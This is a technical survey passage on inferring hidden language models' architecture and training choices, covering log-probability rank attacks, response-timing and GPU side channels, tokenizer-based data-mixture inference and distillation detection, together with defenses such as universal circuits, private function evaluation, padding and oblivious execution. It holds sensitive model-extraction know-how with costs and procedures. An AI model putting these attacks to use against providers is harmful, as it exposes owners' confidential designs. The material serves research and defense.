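Whether OpenAI's models return log-probabilities can depend on how much they are set to reason before answering. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer could get them only after turning reasoning off. Reasoning is off by default in both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, lists log-probabilities and logit bias among the features that reasoning models don't support.

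Google reversed its policy on log-probabilities within a year. In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. A user later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that two Gemini previews had suddenly stopped providing them. In another thread, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked whether this was deliberate. Protecting the architecture is only one possible motive, since detailed scores also help competitors train imitations.

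Other providers still return log-probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes sending a request to every model on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies. Of the 710 endpoints that answered, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities, most of them for up to 20 tokens. Many developers on such services publish their models' weights, and log-probabilities from those models reveal nothing new about the architecture.

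### Estimating the width from single scores

Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* that a user can still estimate the hidden dimension without a logit bias. Their method, NightVision, needs only the log-probability of the token the model generated.

The user sees a token's score only when the model picks that token, so Ellis and colleagues repeated each prompt up to a million times, at a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common. They used 20,000 nonsense prompts of five characters, drawn from emoji, Braille, Arabic and other scripts, because a model spreads probability over many tokens when the text is unfamiliar. They then dropped prompts and tokens with missing scores until they had a complete table, and estimated its rank. The table has to include more than h tokens, or the estimate will be too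 low.

The researchers tested NightVision on 32 open models with up to 30 billion parameters. On average, the estimated hidden dimension was off by 23%. It was exactly right for four models and within 10% for twelve. The average error for mixture-of-experts models was 9%. For the hardest models, the error was 49–64%, possibly because even a million samples per prompt weren't enough.

The attack needs a median of about 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $400,000 at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens. The full set of 20 billion requests would take about 230 days at 1,000 requests per second. Ellis and colleagues calculated that their method uses 12 to 190 times as many tokens as Carlini and colleagues' for a less accurate result. The restrictions have therefore made the hidden dimension expensive to find, though not completely secret. NightVision doesn't work on an interface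 that returns only text.

### Response times and the number of layers

Ellis and colleagues also used response times to estimate depth. A language model first processes the whole prompt and then generates its answer one token at a time. The researchers sent long prompts and asked for very short answers, so that most of the delay came from processing the prompt.

In the usual form of attention, the model compares each token with the others, so the work in each layer grows with the square of the prompt's length. For a prompt of ℓ tokens and a model with L layers, they approximated the time as

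T ≈ α + β · L · h · ℓ².

The constants α and β depend on the hardware and software. The researchers estimated them from models with known architectures, then measured how long the unknown model took on prompts of different lengths and solved for L.

The times reveal only the product of the number of layers and the hidden dimension. Suppose an unknown model slows down with longer prompts exactly as much as a known model with 32 layers and a hidden dimension of 4,096. The product is 131,072 for both models, so the unknown model could have 32 layers and a hidden dimension of 4,096, or 64 layers and a hidden dimension of 2,048. A user who underestimates the hidden dimension by 20% will overestimate the number of layers by 25%.

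Even when the researchers used the true hidden dimension, their estimates of depth were off by about 50% on average for models with at least three billion parameters. The best results were closer, with an error of about 16% for Qwen2.5-7B. For smaller models the error often exceeded 100%, because processing the prompt no longer accounted for most of the delay.

These tests used servers that the researchers controlled. A commercial provider may use unknown chips, split a model across several of them, or queue requests. Ellis and colleagues developed a correction for different hardware but acknowledge that they haven't tested their estimates across varied serving environments.

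The method could also give wrong results for a new kind of architecture. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra has only 12 attention layers among its 108 layers, and the time its Mamba-2 layers take grows in proportion to the prompt's length, not its square. The formula would probably give a layer count far below 108.

To estimate the number of parameters, Ellis and colleagues assume a design like Llama's. With the proportions of Llama 3 8B and a vocabulary of V tokens, the count is approximately

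P ≈ 2Vh + 13Lh².

For 32 layers, a hidden dimension of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the estimate is 8.0 billion parameters. The factor of 13 comes from Llama's attention and feedforward layers, so the estimate relies on details that the owner of a new design would want to hide.

### Estimating size from factual knowledge

A user who sees only a model's text output can estimate the model's size from the facts it can recall. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, wrote 1,400 factual questions, many very obscure, such as what year a little-known museum opened. A model can't work out such facts by reasoning, so it must have stored them in its weights, and a larger model has room for more.

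Li tested 93 open models and found that the share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count. Li's 90% prediction interval for a model's size extends a factor of about three in each direction, so an estimate of 300 billion parameters corresponds to a range of roughly 100 billion to 900 billion. A model that refuses many questions will seem smaller than it is.

Analysts more often estimate a model's size from its speed and price, a method Li considers uncertain by a factor of two or more. In mixture-of-experts models, speed and price depend largely on the parameters used for each token, whereas Li found that factual knowledge follows the total number more closely. If a model's factual knowledge suggested a much larger size than its speed did, an outsider could suspect that it was a mixture of experts. The two estimates would have to differ by more than their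 combined uncertainty, a factor of about six. A model like Kimi K3, which uses only a small share of its experts for each token, might show such a difference. The test wouldn't reveal the number of experts or how the router chooses them.

### Encrypted network traffic

Chatbots usually send their answers a few tokens at a time. Encryption hides the text, but anyone who can watch the connection can still see the size of each packet and when it arrives. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes how to infer the topic of a user's prompt from these patterns. It also reviews earlier work in which researchers inferred the length of each token from packet sizes, or the language of an answer from the total number of tokens.

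Packet timing can reveal that a company uses speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them all in one step. If the main model accepts several tokens, they can arrive together. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a review, explains that this timing also leaks information about the conversation, because the number of accepted tokens depends on how predictable the text is.

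An observer who saw such bursts could also infer that the company uses a draft model, and the largest burst might show how many tokens that model proposes at once. But a company can add or remove a draft model without changing the main network. The attacks in the two works target users' text, and neither describes anyone recovering layers or expert routing from network traffic.

### Encrypted deployments that close the channel

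A model's answers can reveal its architecture only to a party that doesn't already have it. In ordinary two-party computation, and in most zero-knowledge proofs of inference, the user has the architecture from the start. When the owner encrypts the weights and keeps the key, the evaluator can't read the answers, but it already has the circuit. The owner can decrypt each answer and pass on only a chosen token or label, without the scores.

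The opposite arrangement, in which the owner runs the network on the user's encrypted data, can leak more than an ordinary commercial interface. CKKS can't directly compare numbers, so picking the highest logit under encryption takes a lot of computation. It is simplest for the owner to return all the logits and let the user choose after decrypting them. The user can then find the hidden dimension, h, without logit bias and from only slightly more than h answers. Finlayson and colleagues suggest collecting about 1,000 extra, or roughly 5,100 in total for a hidden dimension of 4,096. TurboFHE needed 21.6 seconds to process a prompt with Llama 3 8B, and at that speed collecting the answers would take about 31 hours.

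The small errors that CKKS introduces probably wouldn't prevent this. In Khilar's toy model, the method still found the correct hidden dimension even with random noise about as large as the logits. The owner also can't watch for suspicious prompts, one of the defenses that Carlini and colleagues discuss, because the prompts are encrypted. To keep the hidden dimension secret, the owner would have to disguise it or do the extra computation needed to select the token under encryption.

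In a trusted execution environment, the owner's software decides what leaves the protected region. If it returns only text, neither the rank argument nor NightVision works. Response times are harder to hide from a customer who runs the model on their own machine. The customer can calibrate the timing formula by running published models on the same GPUs, and no other customers' requests disturb the measurements. Depth estimates could therefore be better than those for a remote commercial service, although Ellis and colleagues didn't test a GPU in confidential mode.

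## What can be learned about training choices

A network's owner may care more about the training recipe, meaning the data, optimizer and schedule that produced the weights, than about the hidden dimension or the number of layers. How easily an outsider can learn a training choice depends on the trace it leaves. Some choices still affect how the network runs, such as the precision of its numbers or how many experts handle each token. Others, such as the mixture of languages in the data or training on another model's answers, can leave traces in the outputs or in the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. No one is known to have found traces of the learning-rate schedule, the rules for filtering data or the experiments the developer abandoned.

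### Precision and experts

An operator who can estimate the total size of the encrypted weights and knows how many there are can calculate their precision by division. Eight billion weights in 16 gigabytes have two bytes each, while a four-bit version would take 4 gigabytes. But if the operator has to estimate the number of weights from the model's factual knowledge, the result is too rough to distinguish formats that differ by a factor of two. In the two-party protocols that Xu and colleagues examined, the user doesn't need an estimate because the bit widths are public. Even the exact precision is weak evidence about training, since an owner can train at one precision and compress the finished weights to another.

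*MoEcho* (2025) describes how a program on the same machine as a mixture-of-experts model can measure how much work each expert does and the order in which the experts run. Two of the techniques reached accuracies of 99.2% and 94.3%. The attack targets users' text, which influences the choice of experts. An observer who can tell the experts apart could also count how many handle each token and, over many tokens, how many the model has.

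### Predicting training settings from answers

*Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh et al., 2017) tested whether a network's answers contain information about how its developer trained it. The researchers trained 10,000 small networks to read handwritten digits, varying the layers, the activation function, the optimizer, the batch size (how many examples the network processes between adjustments) and the portion of the data used. They discarded networks below 98% accuracy and combined some of the others into groups, which gave them 11,282 classifiers.

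The researchers then ran the same 100 pictures through 5,000 of these classifiers and trained another network to predict twelve properties of a classifier from its outputs. The table shows how often this network's predictions were correct for 1,000 classifiers not used to train it. For the last column, the researchers designed the pictures to reveal as much information as possible.

| Property | Guessing | Scores for all ten digits | Most likely digit only | All scores, designed pictures |
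|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer (three options) | 33.3% | 71.8% | 36.1% | 79.3% |
| Batch size (three options) | 33.3% | 50.4% | 35.3% | 54.3% |
| Amount of training data | 33.3% | 73.8% | 33.3% | 84.8% |
| Portion of the training data | 14.3% | 90.0% | 30.7% | 95.6% |
| Dropout during training | 50.0% | 94.6% | 56.9% | 95.8% |
| Number of convolutional layers | 33.3% | 67.1% | 38.9% | 80.3% |
| Average of all twelve properties | 34.9% | 73.4% | 39.5% | 80.1% |

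A finished network no longer uses dropout, so the attacks on memory and timing could not detect it. But training with dropout changes the weights, and Oh and colleagues found that the outputs of networks trained this way formed clusters.

An owner who returns only the most likely digit blocks most of this. An attacker trying to identify the optimizer then does only slightly better than guessing, though a specially designed picture helps a little. Oh and colleagues designed one that networks with max pooling tended to classify as a 1 and other networks as a 0. A similar picture for the optimizer identified it correctly 45.7% of the time. Such pictures look unnatural, so an owner might notice them unless they are encrypted.

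Every network in the experiment trained for 100 passes through its data with a learning rate of 0.1, so the results can't show whether a network's answers reveal its learning rate, learning rate schedule or length of training. The same comparison isn't feasible for large language models, because it would require training 5,000 of them. The networks in the experiment had only about 16,000 to 2 million parameters, and each took about five minutes to train.

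For larger image-recognition networks, Oh and colleagues predicted which of five architecture families each of 19 published models belonged to. They were right 90.4% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. They didn't try to predict any of these models' training settings.

An attacker also has to anticipate the owner's choices. In one test, the researchers limited the example classifiers to two of the optimizers and the two smaller batch sizes, then tested the method on classifiers with the third optimizer and the largest batch size. The best version kept 70% of its advantage over guessing on the other ten properties, but it could not identify the third optimizer because none of its examples used it. *DREAM* (2023) points out that the example networks use the same training data as the target, which outsiders can rarely get. It proposes a classifier that also works when the example networks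 are trained on data from a different domain.

### Calculating a setting from the weights and data

Someone who has both the weights and the training data can sometimes calculate a setting directly. Wang and Gong (2018), in *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning*, did this for the regularization strength, which controls how heavily training penalizes large weights. Training then looks for the weights w that minimize

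loss(w) + λ · penalty(w),

where λ is the regularization strength. At a minimum, a small change in any weight makes no difference to this sum, so its gradient is zero:

b + λa = 0,

where b is the gradient of the loss and a is the gradient of the penalty. An attacker with the weights and the data can compute a and b and solve for λ.

Take a model with one weight that predicts y as w times x. The training data has two examples, x = 1 with y = 2 and x = 2 with y = 4, and the penalty is w². Without the penalty, training would find w = 2, which fits both examples exactly. Suppose the attacker sees that w is 1 instead. Setting the gradient to zero gives

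λw = 1 · (2 − w) + 2 · (4 − 2w),

so λ must be 5. A model with many weights gives one equation for each, and Wang and Gong chose the λ that fits all of them best.

They tested values of λ from 0.001 to 1,000 on six datasets with between 100 and 45,210 examples. For regression models, which predict a number, the relative error was below 0.0001. The method also worked on three-layer neural networks, the largest networks they tried.

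The attacker doesn't always need to see the weights. Amazon's machine-learning service kept them secret at the time, but Wang and Gong could calculate a simple model's weights from 200 of its predictions. They had an outside service choose λ while training a model on 3% of a dataset, then worked out λ and used it to retrain on all the data. This cost $0.16 instead of $1.02, and the model's accuracy was within 1% of the more expensive model's.

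Hiding the weights would be a much stronger defense for a large language model, because nobody knows how to calculate all of its weights from its answers. The attacker would also need the training data, which is usually secret. Training of large models often stops before it reaches a minimum, so the gradient isn't zero. Wang and Gong proved that the error in the estimate of λ is proportional to the distance from the minimum when that distance is small.

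Rounding the weights is a less reliable defense. Rounding them to one decimal place increased the error of one regression method by a factor of 10¹¹, but that of another by a factor of only 100. The researchers left the dropout rate, batch size and network architecture to future work.

### What a tokenizer reveals about the data

Developers usually build a language model's tokenizer from a sample of text before training the model. They often publish the tokenizer even when the model is secret, so that customers can estimate what a request will cost. Hayase, Liu and colleagues showed in *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) that the tokenizer contains a surprisingly precise record of the sample.

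Nearly all modern language models use byte-pair encoding. This method starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most common pair of neighboring tokens into a new token. The tokenizer has to store the merges in order because it applies them to new text in that order. The order therefore shows which pairs were most common.

Suppose 1,000 characters of English contain the pair "th" 30 times and a semicolon followed by a line break once. In 1,000 characters of program code, the counts are 5 and 25. If the tokenizer merged the semicolon and line break first, and code made up a share α of the sample, then

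25α + 1(1 − α) ≥ 5α + 30(1 − α),

so α must be at least 59%. Suppose it merged "th" next, ahead of a pair of brackets that occurs 20 times in the code and never in the English. Then

5α + 30(1 − α) ≥ 20α,

so α can be at most 67%. Each later merge adds more inequalities. Hayase and colleagues counted pairs in their own samples of each language or type of text, then looked for the mixture that came closest to satisfying all the inequalities.

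They tested the method on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures. For mixtures of five languages, the estimated shares were typically off by about 0.02 percentage points, compared with 20 for random guesses. For five types of English-language data, such as books, web pages and code, the error was about 1.3 percentage points.

Hayase and colleagues then applied the method to commercial tokenizers. They estimated that 63% of the data for GPT-3.5's tokenizer was code and that 39% of the data for GPT-4o's was in languages other than English. Such estimates don't always describe the developer's own data. The first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's tokenizer, for example, are copied from GPT-3.5's, so the researchers could use only the last 27,744 to study what Meta had added.

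A tokenizer's training data can also differ from the model's. Hayase and colleagues say that the two should ideally match, but developers often design a tokenizer with future models in mind. The estimates are therefore better evidence of a company's priorities than of the exact mixture it used to train a particular model.

Encryption can force a model's owner to reveal the tokenizer. In Themis, for example, every user needs a copy of it to prepare the prompt. An owner who uses a trusted execution environment instead could keep the tokenizer inside the protected region. An owner could also use another company's public tokenizer, which would contain no information about the owner's data.

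### Detecting a copied model

Many companies forbid others from distilling their models, which means training on the models' answers, and disputes over distillation are hard to settle. Mohammadi and colleagues mention the suspicion that DeepSeek copied OpenAI's models, but say no definitive evidence has emerged.

In *Poster*, a short preliminary study, Chen and Du (2026) present a statistical test for whether a model was distilled from a suspected teacher. They train two groups of comparison models, one on the teacher's step-by-step reasoning and the other only on reference answers. They then measure how well each model predicts the teacher's reasoning and compare the suspect with both groups. With Qwen2.5-7B as the teacher and Llama-3.2-3B models as suspects, the test identified every distilled model at a significance level of 0.02, so it should wrongly flag about 2% of independently trained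 models.

The test is promising, but it covered only one teacher and one small type of suspect model. An auditor who didn't know a network's starting point and architecture would find it harder to build good comparison models. Text from popular chatbots is also common on the web, so a model could pick up a teacher's traits without its developer deliberately copying them.

Other methods look for traces of particular training examples. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) builds on membership inference, which tests whether an example was in the training data by checking whether the model predicts it unusually well. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) found that a distilled model is almost certain of its next token more often when the question comes from its distillation data. The comparison that prompted the paper's method covered 20 such questions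 and 20 others.

These methods rely on the model's probabilities, which many commercial interfaces withhold but a homomorphic service that returns all the logits would provide. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to test whether an input was in the training data, for an observer who can time the processor. Some Intel processors have a built-in AI accelerator that switches off parts of itself to save power, and the resulting delays can help show whether the model was trained on that input.

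### Choices with no known trace

The learning-rate schedule affects the weights, but different schedules can have the same effect. Suppose a weight starts at 0 and the gradient is −1 at each of two steps. Each step then adds the learning rate to the weight. Learning rates of 0.3 and 0.1 bring it to 0.4, and so do two steps at 0.2. In a real network the gradient changes during training, so different schedules normally produce different weights. An observer trying to infer the schedule would have to separate its effect from those of the random starting weights and the order of the data, and no study described here has done so.

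Keeping only the schedule secret may not be worth much, since switching between two common schedules made little difference in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations. Data is more valuable, and some of the gain Patel and Han measured from newer training text probably came from better filtering. A tokenizer can show how much code the developer used, but not which code they threw away or why. Membership inference can test whether a model was trained on a particular document, but only if the tester already has the document.

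Abandoned experiments are the hardest to discover. If a company tries 50 designs on small networks and adopts one, the final model's weights contain no record of the other 49. An outsider might see that the company didn't adopt an idea, but couldn't tell whether the idea had failed in testing or had never been tried. Knowing which ideas failed can spare a competitor expensive mistakes.

### Training on someone else's machine

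The evaluator learns far more if it also trains the network. In homomorphic training, it performs each weight update itself, so it knows the optimizer. Plain gradient descent stores only the weights. Momentum, a running average of past gradients, adds one number per weight, and Adam adds two. If each number had its own ciphertext, training the 101,770-weight digit network would require the evaluator to store 101,770 ciphertexts for plain gradient descent, 203,540 with momentum, or 305,310 for Adam.

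The evaluator also knows the number of training steps and the order in which it uses the batches. Trask left the learning rate readable. An owner could hide the values of the learning rate schedule by encrypting the rate and supplying a new ciphertext at every step, but the evaluator would still know where the program applies them.

A trusted execution environment can hide the whole training program, but side channels can still leak information about it. In 2020, Wei and colleagues demonstrated Leaky DNN, an attack that lets someone sharing a GPU learn about a network while it trains. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, the attacker runs many small programs on the same GPU to slow the network down, which allows more measurements per layer. NVIDIA's profiling software records what happens as the GPU switches between the two users. The attacker then uses neural networks to infer the sequence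 of layers from these measurements. Simple design rules, such as convolution usually coming before pooling, help correct mistakes.

Leaky DNN recovered the types and order of layers, the numbers of units and filters, the kernel sizes and the strides of networks such as ZFNet and VGG16. Mohammadi and colleagues don't list the learning rate or its schedule among the results. Multiplying by 0.1 takes as long as multiplying by 0.01, so a change in the learning rate shouldn't affect the timing. Switching to larger batches or longer texts would lengthen each step, so an observer might still be able to tell when one training stage ended and another began.

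NVIDIA's confidential mode turns off the performance counters that such profiling uses. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, a 2026 paper by Kim, Lim and colleagues, describes a method that does not need them. When two programs share a GPU, it normally runs them in turns. The researchers' program only runs an empty loop and measures how long it waits for its next turn. They used the pattern of delays to identify which of 20 known image-recognition networks another program was training, with an average F1 score of 94.4%.

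The score was about the same for two different sets of training pictures, so the delays mainly reflect the architecture. The score fell as low as 50.16% when the number of other programs on the GPU varied. The method picks a network from a list and doesn't recover any training choices. An owner can block the method by reserving the whole GPU.

### What decrypted weights reveal

Someone who breaks the encryption and reads the weights also learns most of the architecture. The digit network's weights consist of a 784 × 128 matrix, a list of 128 biases, a 128 × 10 matrix and a list of ten biases. These sizes show both layers and how they fit together. For a Transformer, the sizes give the hidden dimension and usually the number of layers. Some activation functions are recognizable too. SwiGLU, for example, needs an additional weight matrix in each layer.

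A few details are missing from the weights. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix in an attention step could belong to 32 heads of width 128 or 64 heads of width 64. Kimi K3's weights would show how many experts it has but not how many it uses for each token, and GLM-5.4's weights would not show that some of its layers run twice. A thief without the program or configuration file could try the plausible options and see which one produces sensible text. This would take far less computation than training one new model.

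The weights contain less information about how the network was trained. *Towards Scalable and Versatile Weight Space Learning* (2024) cites work in which researchers trained programs to predict a network's accuracy and other characteristics from its weights. Wang and Gong's method can recover the regularization strength, but only with the training data. A thief can also run the model, read the probability it assigns to any text, and use this to test for distillation or for particular training documents without the limits of a commercial interface.

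Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore treat securing the weights to a suitable level as the first step in protecting a company's insights. In their framework, the company then has to add measures for the code, documents and people that hold the rest of the recipe.

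## Ways to hide the architecture, and what they cost

An evaluator learns a network's layers because it needs a list of operations to carry out. The owner can instead give it a general-purpose program and supply the architecture as encrypted data. The evaluator then learns how large a network the program can handle, but not which network it is running. In its most general form, this multiplies the work about 90-fold for a circuit of a billion gates, before encryption adds its own overhead, and methods that add less work hide less of the architecture.

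### Universal circuits

A universal circuit can imitate any circuit up to a certain size. If p is a string of bits that describes a circuit C, and x is an input, then

U(p, x) = C(x).

The universal circuit U can be public because the owner's secret is now in p, which can be encrypted like any other data. In *Pushing the Limits of Valiant's Universal Circuits*, Liu, Yu and colleagues compare U to a processor, which stays the same whatever program it runs.

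Some of the bits in p set what each gate computes. A gate with two inputs has four possible input combinations, so four bits are enough to store its outputs. For example, 0001 makes it an AND gate and 0110 makes it an XOR gate. The other bits control switches that connect the gates. A typical switch has two inputs and two outputs, and its bit determines whether it passes the two values straight through or swaps them.

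Leslie Valiant showed in 1976 how to arrange the switches efficiently. The universal circuit needs enough switches to give every wire its own path, however the owner's circuit connects its gates. Valiant's method pairs neighboring gates. A small block of switches connects the gates within each pair, and two half-size networks carry the wires between pairs. The same method builds each half-size network from smaller ones.

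In Liu and colleagues' improved version, a network of switches for n gates has size

S(n) = 2S(n/2) + 1.5n.

Halving n repeatedly until little is left takes about log₂ n rounds, and each round adds 1.5n switches, for a total of about 1.5n log₂ n. Each gate can have two incoming and two outgoing wires, so the universal circuit needs two such networks, or about 3n log₂ n switches. In the corresponding version of Valiant's design, each round added 2.5n switches. Liu and colleagues reduced this to 1.5n by rearranging the network so that n of the switches always had the same setting, and then removing them.

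For a billion gates, log₂ n is about 29.9, so the universal circuit has about 90 billion switches. Each switch needs one AND gate and a few XOR gates, for a total of about 360 billion gates. In many protocols, the number of AND gates matters more than the total because XOR gates add very little work. The universal circuit has about 90 times as many AND gates as the original has gates of all kinds, so if only a third of the original gates were ANDs, the number of ANDs would grow about 270-fold.

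The factor of log₂ n can't be avoided, because a gate's input may come from almost any other gate, and specifying which one takes about log₂ n bits. *Improving the Efficiency of Private Function Evaluation via Optimized Universal Circuits* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proved a lower limit of 2n log₂ n AND gates, so future designs can save at most another third.

The overhead is smaller for smaller circuits, as Liu and colleagues' tests show.

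| Circuit | Size (inputs and gates) | AND gates in the universal circuit | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit check | 82 | 1,160 | 14 |
| 32-bit addition | 342 | 6,930 | 20 |
| 32-bit multiplication | 12,202 | 439,000 | 36 |
| SHA-256, a standard hash function | 201,206 | 9.65 million | 48 |

Even a very small neural network is a large circuit by this standard. The digit network needs 101,632 multiplications, which at 32 bits each come to 1.24 billion gates. The universal circuit would have about 112 billion AND gates. A common way of garbling circuits uses 32 bytes per AND gate, so the user would have to download about 3.6 terabytes to classify one picture.

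In *Breaking the Size Barrier*, Disser, Günther and colleagues reduced this somewhat by replacing two-input gates with lookup tables that have several inputs and outputs. For common functions, their universal circuits are 1.13 to 2.18 times smaller than Liu and colleagues'. They calculate a reduction by a factor of 2 for the basic unit of addition and 2.67 for comparisons, both of which neural networks use constantly.

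Simpler numbers help much more. In Aggarwal, Carlson and colleagues' *SOTERIA* (2020), weights can only be −1, 0 or 1, and the values passed between layers are single bits, so a multiplication takes little more than one gate. *SOTERIA* also searches automatically for architectures that run efficiently in garbled circuits, but it doesn't hide the architecture it finds, because both parties know the circuit. An owner could run such a network inside a universal circuit, but its architecture would be limited to very simple numbers.

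### Private function evaluation

Private function evaluation is secure computation in which one party's secret is the function. The simplest method is to run an ordinary two-party protocol on a universal circuit, with the user contributing x and the owner contributing p. The user can see how the circuit's gates connect, but the connections are the same for every network the circuit can simulate.

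Other protocols avoid the factor of log₂ n. Mohassel and Sadeghian's *How to Hide Circuits in MPC* separates hiding the connections from computing the gates. It describes the wiring as a map that assigns an earlier value to each gate input. The parties apply this map to hidden values, so that the user doesn't learn where any value went, and then compute the gates.

Jonathan Katz and Lior Malka had already used homomorphic encryption to design a protocol whose overhead grows only in proportion to the circuit's size. According to *TETRIS* (2024), a system for running private queries on large datasets, later measurements showed that homomorphic protocols of this kind need less communication than universal circuits at every size, and less computation once a circuit has a few thousand gates. Disser and colleagues object that Katz and Malka's protocol is less flexible, because it doesn't fit directly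 into existing software for multi-party computation and can't easily include more than two parties.

*Private Function Evaluation with Linear Complexity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presented the first protocol in which the work grows in proportion to both the circuit's size and the number of parties. It also works on arithmetic circuits, where one gate multiplies two whole numbers. As an arithmetic circuit, the digit network would need about 200,000 gates instead of more than a billion. Each arithmetic gate takes more work than a simple logic gate, however, so the running time would fall by a smaller factor than the gate count.

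Researchers applied private function evaluation to machine learning long before large language models. *Generalized Universal Circuits for Secure Evaluation of Private Functions* (Sadeghi and Schneider, 2008) extended universal circuits to gates with many inputs and used them to classify data. A unit in a neural network is naturally a gate of this kind, and breaking it into two-input gates would make the universal circuit much larger.

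Some protocols designed for neural networks hide part of the architecture with less overhead. *Oblivious Neural Network Computing via Homomorphic Encryption* (Orlandi, Piva and Barni, 2007) kept the weights and activation functions secret from the user. *Popcorn* (2021) hides everything except the number of units in each layer. For the digit network, the user would see the numbers 784, 128 and 10, but not whether the first layer was fully connected or convolutional. The user would still learn the number and width of the layers, which is much of what a competitor would want to know about a conventional network.

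Semi-private function evaluation, a weaker form of private function evaluation, deliberately reveals part of the function. One version hides what each gate computes but shows how the gates connect. Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Function Recovery Attacks in Gate-Hiding Garbled Circuits using SAT Solving*, attack this version with software that searches for gate functions consistent with the known connections. Even without such attacks, this version wouldn't suit an owner who wants to hide an architecture, because the connections are a large part of the architecture.

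Another version splits the function into public and private parts and uses universal circuits only for the private ones. Disser and colleagues describe using it for car insurance prices, where everyone knows that older drivers usually get a discount. The owner of a Transformer with one unusual block could similarly make the standard layers public and hide only that block. The user would know where the block was and roughly how large it could be, but not what it computed.

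### Padding a standard network

Many owners can place their network inside a larger standard network instead of using a circuit that can imitate every possible program. This works if their network differs from the standard one only in depth and width. Unused units get zero weights, and unused layers pass their input on unchanged. The owner then encrypts all the weights, including the zeros, so the evaluator can't tell which parts are in use.

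Suppose a network has 8 fully connected layers of width 512, and the owner places it inside a network with 16 layers of width 1,024. The number of multiplications rises from

8 × 512² = 2,097,152 to 16 × 1,024² = 16,777,216,

which is 8 times as many. Doubling the width accounts for a factor of 4, and doubling the depth for a factor of 2. The number of encrypted weights also rises 8-fold.

The owner can make a layer pass its input on by setting each unit's weight for its own position to 1 and all its other weights to 0. ReLU doesn't change positive numbers or zeros, so the layer has no effect if its input comes from another ReLU layer. But the polynomial that replaced ReLU under homomorphic encryption in the image network described earlier turns 1 into 1.06, so several unused layers in a row would distort the data. To avoid this, the owner could encrypt the polynomial's coefficients too,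 and choose them so that the polynomial returns its input in unused layers.

For a Transformer, the owner can add the do-nothing layers described in *Hollow-LLM Attack*. Making the Transformer wider takes more care because RMSNorm divides a vector by the root of its average squared value. Doubling the vector's length by adding zeros halves that average, which makes the normalized values √2 times larger. The owner can correct this by dividing the next weights by √2.

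The evaluator still learns an upper limit on the network's size. If the owner always chooses the smallest standard size that fits, the evaluator also learns a lower limit. For example, if the standard depths are 8, 16 and 32 layers, a 16-layer shell suggests a network with 9 to 16 layers. An owner can hide the lower limit by using a single large shell for every model, but then the smallest models take much more computation to run.

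Padding also fails if the evaluator's software or hardware handles zeros differently. *SOTERIA* gains speed by dropping connections with zero weight from the circuit, so both parties would see where the zeros were. On a physical chip, multiplying by zero tends to use less power, so someone with a probe might be able to spot the unused units. The owner could instead fill unused space with pairs of units whose outputs cancel, so few of the padding weights would be zero.

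A new kind of layer can't hide in a standard shell because the shell only contains standard operations. No choice of weights turns an attention layer into a Mamba-2 layer. The owner could run several types at every position and use encrypted numbers to select one of them:

y = s₁A(x) + s₂M(x) + s₃E(x).

Here A, M and E are three types of layer, and one of the selectors s₁, s₂ and s₃ is 1 while the others are 0. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra has 108 layers of three types. Hiding their order this way would mean computing 324 layers, or about three times the work if all the types took the same amount of computation. This would protect a secret arrangement of known layers but not a new type of layer, because the evaluator would need instructions for computing it. Hiding those instructions would take a universal circuit or another form of private function evaluation.

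### Making networks look alike in trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment hides the program, so the owner doesn't need a universal circuit. But the operator can still observe memory addresses, transfers, timing and power, and the owner has to make these look the same for different networks.

Oblivious execution prevents memory addresses from revealing secrets. *TENNOR* (Qu, Ateniese and colleagues, 2026) defines a computation as oblivious if its pattern of memory accesses depends only on public information. The program can't use a secret to decide which address to read, which branch to take or how often to repeat a loop. Oblivious RAM, a general method for achieving this, adds extra reads and writes and keeps moving the data, so an observer can count the accesses but can't tell which data each one fetched.

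*Neural ORAM* considers using oblivious RAM to hide a network's structure. It notes that general oblivious RAM adds very high overhead, which is a particular problem for neural networks because they access memory heavily. Oblivious RAM also reveals the total number of accesses, so the owner would have to add dummy accesses up to a fixed maximum.

In *TENNOR*, Qu and colleagues tested a more specialized method. They trained networks with very wide layers inside Intel's TDX, activating only a few units for each input. The choice of units could reveal something about the input, so they hid that choice. Their method was 13 to 470 times as fast as one based on a common form of oblivious RAM, and it shortened one training run from 208 hours to about 26 minutes. However, it is designed to stop memory accesses from revealing the values in the data, not to hide the layers. It also treats the number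 and positions of the nonzero input features as public, and excludes timing and power attacks.

An ordinary Transformer may not need oblivious RAM, since it reads the same weights in the same order for every token. An owner could divide all the matrices into equal-sized blocks and read a fixed number of blocks per token, some of them dummies. An observer would then see no boundaries between matrices. The intermediate results would need similar treatment, or their sizes would still reveal the layers.

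Constant-time execution hides differences in speed. If an owner's models take between 20 and 50 milliseconds per token, the software could make every token take 50 milliseconds by waiting when a model finishes early. The fastest model would then run at 40% of its normal speed. Someone with a power meter could still see when the chip started waiting, so the owner would have to fill that time with dummy calculations, which use electricity.

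Layer obfuscation changes the apparent structure of a network without changing its answers. The tool NeurObfuscator can split one layer into several. The digit network's hidden layer of 128 units could run as two separate layers of 64, with their outputs joined afterwards. An observer would see two matrix multiplications instead of one, although the amount of arithmetic would be the same. Such changes can add little overhead, but an observer who expects them could try to reconstruct the original layers. A recognizer trained on disguised networks might learn to do this automatically.

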